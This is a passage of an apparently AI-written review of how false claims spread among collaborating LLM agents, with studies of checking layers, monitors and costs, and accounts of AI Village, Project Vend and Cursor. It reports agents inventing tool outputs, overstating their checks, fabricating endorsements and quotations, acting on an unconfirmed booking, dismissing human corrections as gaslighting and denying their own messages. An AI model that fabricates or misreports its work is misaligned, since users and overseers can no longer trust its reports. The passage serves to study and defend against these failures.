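Detecting a false claim without blocking it was hardly better than doing nothing. Similarly, agents in Vaid's experiments on cheating still copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected but left in the shared record.

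The results on LangGraph were weaker. With one persuasive message, the lightest setting avoided the error in 58% of runs, and looking up evidence raised this to about 85%. With the other message, all three settings avoided it in 76.7% of runs, so more checking made no difference. The guard and the restrictions on agents' order also reached only 78 to 79% there. The error may have reached the final result by a route that none of these methods covered.

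The experiment is also limited more generally because the layer looked up its evidence in a knowledge base that the researchers had built. A real team may have no such source for the claims that matter most. To help the river team, the layer would need an up-to-date entry on which archive receives new measurements, and finding that out was part of the team's job. The experiment is good evidence that the layer can block false claims when it has a reliable source, but it can't show how often such a source exists.

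### Checks on general knowledge

Evidence is easier to find for general-knowledge questions. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested three defences on teams of six agents that answered 1,317 such questions. Checking claims against external evidence lowered the rate of false claims from 11.8% to 8.9%. Giving less weight to unreliable agents lowered it to 9.7%, and isolating them lowered it to 10.4%. All three together lowered it to 7.2%. Only 2.6% of the 85,022 claims lacked enough evidence for a verdict. That share would probably be much higher in new research.

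The checker can also become a source of errors. When Jamshidi corrupted it in a team without the combined defence, the rate of false claims rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. This was worse than corrupting one or two ordinary agents.

Even when no claims are blocked, agents can correct many unsupported ones on familiar topics. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, later agents corrected or weakened 55% of the unsupported claims they received, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Some of the remaining changes removed claims or introduced errors into correct ones. A strict checking layer would therefore add less on topics the models know well than on project-specific facts.

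### Claims that come with a source

A simpler form of grounding is to check only whether a claim has a suitable source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for doing this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents read invented documents and proposed claims for a shared memory. A rule determined which claims were admitted, and a separate agent then answered questions using only that memory.

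When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of cases, whether the agent was Claude Opus 5 or one of three much smaller models. When the memory also held a competing true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%.

The next table covers cases in which an agent received a false document and a second document that copied it. It shows how often the answering agent ended up repeating the false claim:

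| Rule for admitting a claim | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy marked as an official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Require two sources that aren't near-duplicates | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Require an official source | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Require two sources, with perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule in the last row can't be used in practice because it relies on the researchers' own list of which document copied which. It also admitted a false claim 95% of the time when a second source independently stated the same claim.

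Li and colleagues also tested a published consistency check called A-MemGuard. With three of the four models, it rejected at most 1% of false claims, because each came with a document that supported it. The river team's note would pass for the same reason. The rule that required an official source rejected 84 to 88% of false claims across all the scenarios, but it accepted only 13 to 48% of true ones.

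### Invented and misreported outputs

Checking claims against tool outputs fails if an agent can make up the outputs. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the share of wrong runs that involved invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models. The surrounding software was partly responsible. In 462 runs, a model wrote a tool request and its final answer in a single output, and the software accepted the answer before the tool had run. A checking layer should therefore read outputs from the tool's log, not from an agent's account of them.

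Agents also overstate how much they have checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report. A program can catch this failure by comparing the files an agent opened with the required files.

Agents can also act on unsupported reports. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights announced, without looking at the page, that the booking was confirmed. It then added both flights to a real calendar, although the booking was incomplete.

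Whether an agent reports a failed tool honestly depends heavily on how the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked agents for values that only a tool could supply, and made the tool return nothing usable. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. Under the main prompt, the model was always honest when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned a blacked-out value, 45% of the model's answers were dishonest. It either presented a value as real or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. When the tool returned outdated or expired data, 19% of answers were dishonest.

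Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall. Every tool output in these cases was unusable, so the figures don't show how often the instruction would make an agent reject good data. The instruction also relies on the agent noticing a problem, and an analysis agent might well mark the file from archive B "OK".

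In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults into the files, databases and web services that four agents used. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs. When a tool denied access outright, they did so in 15% of runs and reported the failure or gave no result in 78%.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. The first version, which asked a language model whether each final answer was invented, rejected almost as many right answers (39) as wrong ones (46). A later version relied mainly on code that looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. With this monitor, invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of the gain may come from a stronger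 model that also supervised the agents' individual steps.

Recalculation can't catch errors in the tool output itself. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Adding up the retrieved rows gives 32,000 again, so the answer matches the tool output and passes the check. The river team's flat trend would also pass.

### What a passed check leaves open

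An agent can also have the right output and fail to use it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered 158 questions with a chemistry simulator whose reports could be hundreds of thousands of characters long. Some agents received the full report, and others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents that chose lines gave it as their answer less often. Checking the logs to confirm that the simulator ran and produced the right value would not have caught this failure. Telling the agents that the report was authoritative largely fixed it.

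A test run has a different weakness because it supports a claim only as far as the test is right. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty test failed every correct program and passed the ones that cheated. A test can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. If the river team computed the expected trend from archive B's file, a program that reproduced the flat trend would pass.

Machine-checked proofs leave less room for error, because a program verifies that every step follows from the stated assumptions. But someone still has to translate the original claim into formal language, and the proof checker can't verify that the translation is faithful. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose an agent tries to prove that a process never loses more than it gains, and writes this as "gains minus losses is at least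 zero", using natural numbers. That statement can be proved for any process, even one that loses more than it gains. A reader who knows the intended claim therefore has to inspect the formal statement, though not every step of the proof.

Many research judgements can't be settled by a tool. The river team has to decide how high the water must rise to count as a flood, and whether measurements are still comparable after someone moves the gauge. A program can show how the trend changes under each choice, but it can't determine which choice fits the question. A rule that admits only claims with tool outputs would either keep such judgements out of the shared record or encourage agents to attach outputs that don't support them.

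### Several instruments and informative labels

Combining several checks that are unlikely to fail together can compensate for the faults of each. Suppose a single check passes 10% of false claims. If a claim must pass two such checks whose errors are independent, only 1% of false claims get through (0.1 × 0.1). As with repeated derivations, the gain shrinks if both checks rely on the same faulty source.

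Requiring two checks also rejects more true claims, since 19% now fail at least one check (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A team can lose fewer true claims by marking a claim as disputed when the checks disagree, instead of deleting it.

The river team could check archive B against measurements from another organisation's gauge upstream or against newspaper reports of floods in the past six years. Either could reveal floods missing from the archive.

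Labels are a way to handle claims that no tool can settle. The lightest setting of Xie and colleagues' layer used them for every uncertain claim and still did well on two of the three frameworks. Part of that success came from blocking claims that contradicted the confirmed record, so it isn't clear how much the labels achieved alone.

Labels also need updating when the facts change. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that tracks where each entry came from and lets newer information replace outdated entries. This would have helped the river team only if someone had recorded that the archive's staff had given up the move.

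Even without that record, the search agent could label its note with what it had and hadn't checked: "Source: a notice from six years ago. Not checked: whether archive A still receives measurements." The analysis agent would then know what to query before fitting a trend.

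## What has been observed in working agent teams

In the experiments, researchers planted the errors or chose the questions. Several operators have also published accounts of agent teams that made unplanned mistakes while working for weeks or months on open-ended jobs. These teams kept memories and shared files throughout, so a false claim could last much longer than in a debate of a few rounds.

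Accounts of working agent teams can show that something happens, but usually not how often or why. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the project's events "existence proofs" and warns against generalising from them. The accounts rarely include a second team that did the same job without the remedy. Operators also choose what to publish, and an absurd failure makes a better story than a mistake that another agent corrected. Mistakes that every agent shares and no person notices are missing from these accounts.

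Operators can miss agents' deliberate fabrications even when they watch closely. AI Village's staff wrote in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that they had never noticed an agent state an intention to lie and then do it. Tekofsky reports that when they later went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, they found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did.

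### Weak checking in recorded runs

MAST-Data, a collection of 1,642 records of agent teams, gives some idea of how often failures occur, though the teams were working on test tasks, not in real use. They were built with seven software frameworks, and each record is marked for 14 types of failure. The types fall into three groups: faults in the design or instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and faults in checking. The last group covers missing or incomplete checks, wrong checks and stopping too early.

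At least one checking fault appeared in 55.2% of the runs, or nearly three quarters of the 75.3% that had any fault. The share with missing or weak checks must be somewhat lower, because checking faults here include stopping too early. Recording a fault doesn't establish that it caused a wrong result or that agents shared a false belief.

Misunderstandings between agents appeared in 53.3% of runs, and He estimated that about 6% of handovers between agents cause one. At that rate, 59% of runs with 14 handovers and 66% of runs with 17 would contain at least one misunderstanding. The observed figures were 62% and 60% for the two frameworks whose typical runs had 14 and 17 handovers. This fit is partly expected, because He estimated the rate largely from these two frameworks. A run that has already gone wrong may also need more handovers, which would make handovers look more harmful than they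 are.

### A contact list that never existed

In the AI Village, a public project run by AI Digest, the model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Each agent in the project has a computer, internet access, a memory file it writes itself and a group chat with the others. Between April and December 2025, 19 models from five developers took part.

AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, searched for a contact list after o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. They kept searching even after several people told them in the chat that the file had never existed. Claude Opus 4 then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, where it found the addresses of the other agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three event venues. The agents gave up after four days, working two hours a day.

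Mixing models didn't stop this claim from spreading, and may be why the team had the claim at all. AI Village reports that o3 often filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated the data as real, probably because it had shortened its notes in the meantime. None of the other agents had this habit, but they tended to believe a colleague's statements without checking and copy them into their own memories. A team of only Claude agents might never have searched for the list, though it would have had other faults.

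The operator removed o3 from the project after months of similar incidents. This is consistent with the mixed-team experiment, in which teammates did worse with an unreliable newcomer than with copies of their own model.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

The agents later had the goal of reducing global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its staff separately turned the agents down.

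Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". AI Village followed the claim through the agents' emails:

| Agent | What its emails said about the tool |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found it valuable, and a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally |
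| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and other charities were joining |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| GPT-5 | Similar claims about Heifer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing false |

Opus 4.1 had received one of the two rejections itself and understood it. Its memory file, which it saw at every step, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Recording the evidence wasn't enough, because nothing connected it to the claim it contradicted.

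GPT-5 repeated the claim despite coming from another developer. Gemini's emails stayed accurate, but there is no report that it corrected anyone. In the model of spreading claims, an agent that resists a claim without sharing its doubts also does little to help the rest of the team. Gemini sent only seven emails, too few to be sure that it resisted the claim. When the agents promoted a puzzle game soon afterwards, most of the Claude agents sent about five to ten accurate emails before making errors.

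In the game campaign, the Claude agents invented teachers who used the game, quotations from them and user numbers, even though no colleague had made a false claim for them to build on. The Heifer story may therefore have grown partly because the agents shared a tendency to exaggerate in promotional emails, and not only because they copied each other. A Claude reviewer might well have had the same tendency. A program that let an agent name a partner only with the partner's acceptance attached would have blocked the Heifer claim in either case.

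Sharing information in the Village also had benefits. When the agents competed to play games, they announced which ones they were doing well at, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the staff repeated the task without the shared chat, the agents stayed with the first game they found. Copying probably worked better here because agents that switched could see their own scores, whereas agents that repeated the Heifer claim got no such feedback. Still, when Tekofsky and her colleagues tried single agents on the Village's goals, they were typically about as effective as the whole group.

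### Evidence that the agents explained away

A team of agents can reject a correction even when it comes from people who don't share the team's mistake. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how agents spent a day looking for an invented document. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to gaslight them and counted their own records of the search as evidence that the document was real. A Claude agent wrote in a history of the Village that they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

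In another case, the agents dropped a true claim. They were building a game together, and each day a roll of a virtual die secretly made some of them saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in the group chat that it was one. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet denied having written it. Opus 4.6 then produced the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The team lost confidence in the claim even though a sincere dissenter had good evidence for it. Software that fetched the message from the chat log and showed it to everyone would probably have settled the dispute.

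More scepticism towards colleagues would have helped with the contact list but done harm here. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports the same point with experiments. In one, agents had to notice that one of their four sources was lying, which an agent that trusts everyone would fail to do. In another, groups of four agents had to act on facts that were each known to only one member, as in the hidden-profile experiments with people. An agent that trusts nobody fails this test. A model called Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of the group tasks, and the other models in only 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

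The Village's best-documented correction involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote for weeks in 2026 that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer and blocking its network. Contrary evidence didn't help at first. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, Gemini made a more specific web search, got ordinary results and concluded that it had slipped past the adversary's keyword filter. On that premise, a search supported the belief whether it failed or succeeded, so requiring a tool output would not have corrected it.

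In June the operator asked all the other agents to help. It moved them into one chat room, let them control Gemini's computer remotely and told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real".

1. Several agents told Gemini that it might be wrong and asked it not to change its firewall.
2. They proposed two simple tests: fetching a web page from the command line and simulating the installation of a program.
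3. GPT-5.4 checked the network itself and found that the page Gemini thought was blocked loaded normally.
4. Both of Gemini's tests succeeded, and it withdrew its claim about the adversary.

AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the breakthrough took nine minutes. According to the Claude-written summary, the whole recovery took about three hours, including setting up the software Gemini had been trying to install. A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory, but by then Gemini was blaming software bugs for its mistakes.

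This team had models from several developers, sincere disagreement and direct tests, so the case can't show which of them mattered. The mix of models wasn't enough by itself, because the same models were on the project during the weeks when Gemini held the belief, though some may not have seen its messages until the operator moved everyone into one room. Gemini was also alone in its belief, so any tendency to go along with the majority favoured the truth, unlike in the search for the contact list, where the majority was wrong.

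The tests may have worked better than the earlier search because other agents had chosen them to find out whether the network worked. A team could do this routinely by writing down, before each test, which result would count against the claim.

### A manager with the same blind spots

In Project Vend, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had sold goods at a loss and given discounts to almost anyone who asked, so Anthropic gave it a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Seymour set sales targets and acted as a kind of reviewer, since financial decisions needed its approval.

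Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour, the manager, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers and approved about eight times as many. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable, but counting only discounts would have made Seymour look successful.

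Seymour also missed mistakes that Claudius had missed. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because they were the same model. That is plausible and agrees with the finding that strong models accept more wrong answers from their own family. But Anthropic didn't try a manager from another developer, which might also have missed such an obscure law.

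Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them seems to have helped more. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. This simple form of grounding worked on facts that the agent could look up. The shop may also have done better because Anthropic switched to newer models, improved the tools and rewrote the instructions, and because the employees grew tired of bargaining.

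### Judges and reviewers in large coding teams

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described several versions of a system in which hundreds of agents write one program. Its first large project was a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a version in which planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. An earlier integrator, which controlled quality and resolved conflicts for all the agents, had caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

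Cursor later dropped the judge as well, because the agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a design in which one lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and decided when the work was done. The lead agent soon began to declare the work finished too early, among other problems, which Lin attributes to the number of roles it had at once. The loss of a separate judge may have contributed, but the final design had no separate judge either. That design separated planning from coding again, and workers reported their doubts and any departures from the plan to the planner that had given them the task.

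Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Other agents usually fixed small mistakes soon afterwards, and the error rate stayed low and steady. In the planted-error experiments, by contrast, mistakes spread to nearly everyone. The kind of mistake probably explains the difference. A typo in code makes the program fail to build, so the next agent notices it, whereas the river team's file from archive B opened normally.

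A mistaken premise persisted in the browser project. The agents couldn't extend the first version's design into a full browser, and Lin attributes this to the original instructions, which the agents followed without question. A reviewer that judged the work against those instructions would have approved it. The case fits the finding that an error in the input shared by all agents does much more damage than an error in one agent's input.

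Cursor tested a later version of the system by having it rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that some reviewers see a worker's whole record, some only its output and some only the code, and that some run on a different model. He reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything but that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers who tend to miss different faults catch more together. He suspects the reviewers contributed a great deal to the quality of the result.

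The comparison with the older system can't confirm this, because Cursor also changed how agents merged their work, divided up decisions and recorded them. With the same models and the same four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85% of a set of database tests that the agents didn't know about, and the old one passed between 11 and 77%. Every run of the new system eventually passed all the tests, including two that used a single model for both planners and workers, so mixing models in those roles wasn't necessary.

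Agents working separately can also find things that a well-organised team misses. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decision. The team found 266 flaws. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21, including nine that the team had missed. The team could choose where to look and the separate agents couldn't, which may explain much of the difference. The counts also don't show how many false findings the arbiter rejected or let through.

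In Cursor's new system, agents record each design decision in a shared document, and code that depends on a decision contains a link to it that software checks. When two planners make conflicting decisions, another agent reconciles the documents, and the change reaches the dependent code through the links. A similar link from the flood analysis to the note about archive B would have shown the river team which results to redo once somebody corrected the note, but it wouldn't have revealed that the note was wrong.

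The system also keeps a guide that the agents write for one another, and software shows every agent the guide's main page at startup. Lin calls the early results promising. A useful warning reaches the whole team this way, but so would a false one, and agents that had all read it could no longer check it independently.

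## What each remedy costs in tokens, time and throughput

A remedy can increase a team's computation and delay, and reduce its throughput. *Computation* is the number of tokens all the agents read and write for one task. *Delay* is the time from the start of a task to its result. *Throughput* is the number of tasks the team finishes per day. A remedy can have a large effect on one of these and a small effect on another, because agents can work in parallel and a team can have several tasks under way at once.

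### Three agents and a checker

Suppose the river team answers the same flood question for many rivers. Each of its three steps takes ten minutes and 10,000 tokens, and each agent starts on the next river as soon as it passes on its work. One river takes 30 minutes, but the team finishes a river every ten minutes, or 144 a day.

The developer considers two remedies. In one, a second search agent and a second analysis agent start from the original question and work alongside the first pair. In the other, a single checker inspects every message before release, which takes five minutes and 2,000 tokens per message.

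| Arrangement | Tokens per river | Time per river | Rivers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 144 |
| Search and analysis done twice in parallel | 50,000 | 30 minutes | 144 |
| One checker for every message | 36,000 | at least 45 minutes | 96 |
| Two checkers sharing the messages | 36,000 | 45 minutes | 144 |
| One checker for the search note only | 32,000 | 35 minutes | 144 |

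The second derivation increases token use by two thirds and adds almost no delay. The single checker increases token use by only a fifth but cuts daily output by a third, because it spends 15 minutes on the three messages it gets for each river. Adding more search or writing agents would only lengthen its queue. Cursor removed its integrator agent for much the same reason.

Parallel work loses some time when agents vary in speed, because the team has to wait for the slowest. If an agent takes either 8 or 12 minutes with equal probability, it averages 10, but the slower of two such agents averages 11. In the coding teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied, the slowest agent typically finished each round 2.6 seconds after the average agent when each had fixed tasks, and 1.4 seconds after when agents picked their own.

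A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, limits how much extra agents can speed up a task. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *n*)

If a fifth of the work has to pass through one checker, adding agents can't make the team more than five times as fast as a single agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that, on tasks whose steps mostly depended on one another, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast.

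Discussion uses many tokens mainly because agents read one another's messages. In same-model debates on mathematics, the Qwen agents studied by Bertalanič and Fortuna used 18,240 tokens per problem, compared with 5,396 when they revised alone. They wrote about 2,400 tokens in both cases, so nearly all of the difference was reading. Providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so the difference in cost would be smaller.

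### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A single agent could spend the same tokens on more work of its own. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison across 260 configurations and six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are now mostly several generations old. This is a different group from the one that counted matching wrong answers.

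| Layout | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Everyone to everyone | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Hub | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hub plus direct messages between workers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The overheads count turns because Kim and colleagues meant every layout to use about 4,800 tokens per task. On that budget, agents in the last layout would have had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as a single agent. But the paper also reports 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 13.6 for that layout, although the two solved almost the same share of tasks. That would require the team to use about five times as many tokens, so it isn't clear how well the budgets matched.

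The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Best team layout | Worst team layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

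The results range from a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a relative loss of 70% on planning. Financial questions were easy to divide, so one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. The planning tasks were short sequences of steps. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used its budget on messages about it.

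Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks, but the evidence for this threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The term for a shrinking benefit from extra agents was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The effect that held up in their stricter tests was that, as expected, teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on.

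The paper's figures for *error amplification* are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Amplification was 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a hub, where a coordinator could check the workers' results. The 17.2 does not mean that separate agents made 17 times as many errors. They failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as many.

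Amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis controlled for other factors (p = 0.658). This is only weak evidence that it has no effect, because each layout had one fixed value for each property, such as amplification or overhead, and five layouts are too few to separate the effects of that many properties. The layout with separate agents also didn't test independent re-derivation, since the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

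Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams on the web research task. The seven teams with a hub averaged 12.6 percentage points below a team of only the stronger model, while the six in which all agents communicated with each other averaged 2 points above it. Twelve of the 13 teams combined a strong and a weak model from the same developer, so the results are weak evidence about mixing developers. The only team that mixed developers, with a Gemini coordinator and GPT-5 workers, scored 17%, which was 20 points below its comparison team. The comparisons are also uncertain, because the paper gives the strong Claude team's score as 43% in one place and 32% in another. Depending on which is correct, one mixed team scored either one point below it or ten points above it.

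### Reviewing at the end or at every step

A reviewer that inspects only finished work runs far less often than one that inspects every message. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into coding agents, using seven recent models. Some gave the agent an instruction or reminder to verify its work. In others, when the agent tried to finish, software either asked for another check or rejected the attempt and told the agent to keep working. Four used a separate critic, which started without the agent's conversation history, ran its own tests and returned its findings. Some of these critics received a record of the agent's work.

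| Kind of check | Gain on command-line tasks | Cost | Gain on software repairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to verify | 3.3 points | 1.08× | 3.9 points | 0.94× |
| First attempt to finish rejected | 2.1–6.0 points | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1–6.2 points | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9–9.5 points | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9–6.6 points | 1.00–1.04× |

The costs are in money and include the agent's revisions. On command-line tasks, the critic was cheaper and more effective than making the agent continue by itself, so extra computation alone doesn't explain its benefit. The critic always ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, so most agents had a reviewer from another developer. But on average, Qwen3.7-Max, from the critic's own developer, gained the most on command-line tasks, while Kimi gained the most on software repairs. Individual results move in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests fewer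 than 30 tasks per benchmark, so these differences between models may be noise.

Checking every action takes many more tokens. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small models handled airline and retail requests, each checking its own proposed actions. This took 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent without checks, although part of the increase came from an added planning step. After the verifier blocked an action, agents went on to complete the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never on the harder retail tasks. Stronger models would probably recover more often, but each check would still use tokens even when the action was fine.

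### The price of a usable result

Comparing the cost of single runs can make a weak remedy look cheap. Xie and colleagues report the tokens and time of usable runs for each defence against a planted false message. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, and the team can recognise and repeat them, then

cost per usable result = cost per run / share of runs that succeed

| Method | Tokens per run | Usable results | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
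|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 12,749 | 32% | 39,800 | 287 |
| Claim checking, uncertain claims only labelled | 21,227 | 88% | 24,100 | 170 |
| Claim checking, evidence for influential agents' claims | 30,844 | 91% | 33,900 | 197 |
| Claim checking, evidence for all uncertain claims | 57,610 | 93% | 61,900 | 234 |
| Guard on whole messages | 19,902 | 11% | 180,900 | 898 |
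| Restrictions on which agent acts next | 13,323 | 16% | 83,300 | 408 |

Light claim checking costs two thirds more than self-review per run, but 40% less per usable result once repeated runs are counted. The strictest setting costs more than self-review on both measures.

The calculation underestimates how many tokens self-review needs, because it assumes that each repeated run has an independent 32% chance of success. The chance was only about 6% against the persuasive messages, so a team facing one would need about 17 attempts and more than 200,000 tokens.

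The ranking also depends on whether anyone notices the failures. With self-review, 68 of 100 runs ended with the false claim in the final result, and almost none failed otherwise. With the guard, 21 runs contained the false claim and another 68 produced nothing usable. A missing result is easy to spot and repeat, but a result that rests on a false claim looks the same as a sound one.

If nobody notices the false results, the team doesn't repeat any runs. Self-review then uses the fewest tokens of the six methods, at 12,749 per run, but its result is wrong about two thirds of the time, and those errors harm the team later, when someone acts on them.

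### When a remedy pays for itself

A developer can compare that later loss with the price of prevention. A remedy is worth having if

extra cost per task < errors prevented per task × loss from each error

Suppose deriving a flood trend a second time costs 5 dollars. If 2% of the team's trends are wrong and the second derivation catches half of those, it prevents one error per 100 tasks, so it pays off if a wrong trend costs more than 500 dollars. False alarms raise that threshold. If one task in ten produces a harmless disagreement that costs 10 dollars to resolve, the average cost of checking rises to 6 dollars per task and the break-even loss to 600 dollars. If checking limits throughput, the value of the tasks the team no longer finishes is also a cost.

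Applied to the figures from Xie and colleagues, the rule shows how quickly stricter checking becomes expensive:

| Change | Extra tokens per run | Fewer false results per 100 runs | Tokens per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| From self-review to labels | 8,478 | 57 | about 15,000 |
| From labels to evidence for influential agents' claims | 9,617 | 3.4 | about 280,000 |
| From there to evidence for all uncertain claims | 26,766 | 1.4 | about 1.9 million |

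The figures in the last two rows are rough because they rest on small differences. All three are also too low for ordinary work, since every run in the experiment contained a planted false message. If only one run in twenty contained one, and the checks used as many tokens in the other runs, preventing an error with labels would take about 300,000 tokens instead of 15,000.

How often errors occur matters in the same way for checking sources. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, found that language models cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent per citation. Agents that searched for evidence cost another two to five times as much without a matching gain. The study recommends language models mainly where errors are common, or where a person reviews the flagged citations and can dismiss false alarms. A team could run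 rule-based tools on every citation and use the more expensive checks only on those the rules can't settle.

With a fixed token budget, the cost of checking takes the form of less time for the work itself. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off for chains of agents. Each agent has to divide its budget between doing its step, a check and one possible retry. An invented example shows how the balance can tip:

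1. An agent that spends its whole budget on the step fails 10% of the time.
2. If it sets tokens aside for a check and a retry, its first attempt fails 14% of the time.
3. The check catches 60% of these failures, and the retry fixes 70% of those it catches. The final failure rate is 0.14 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 8.1%, so checking helps.
4. If the check catches only 30%, the final rate is 0.14 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.7), or 11.1%, and the agent would have done better without it.

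### The remedies side by side

The table gives dissenters and reviewers separate rows because their costs and results differ so much. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The reviewer row uses the critic experiments instead of Song's finding that two different models caught more planted errors, because that finding may only mean that the second reviewer was better.

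| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-model team | Votes from the three most accurate models scored 2.8 points higher than three answers from the best one | About as many answers as a same-model vote, plus testing the models beforehand | Moderate for voting, conflicting for discussion. Gap: how far mixing slows the spread of a false claim |
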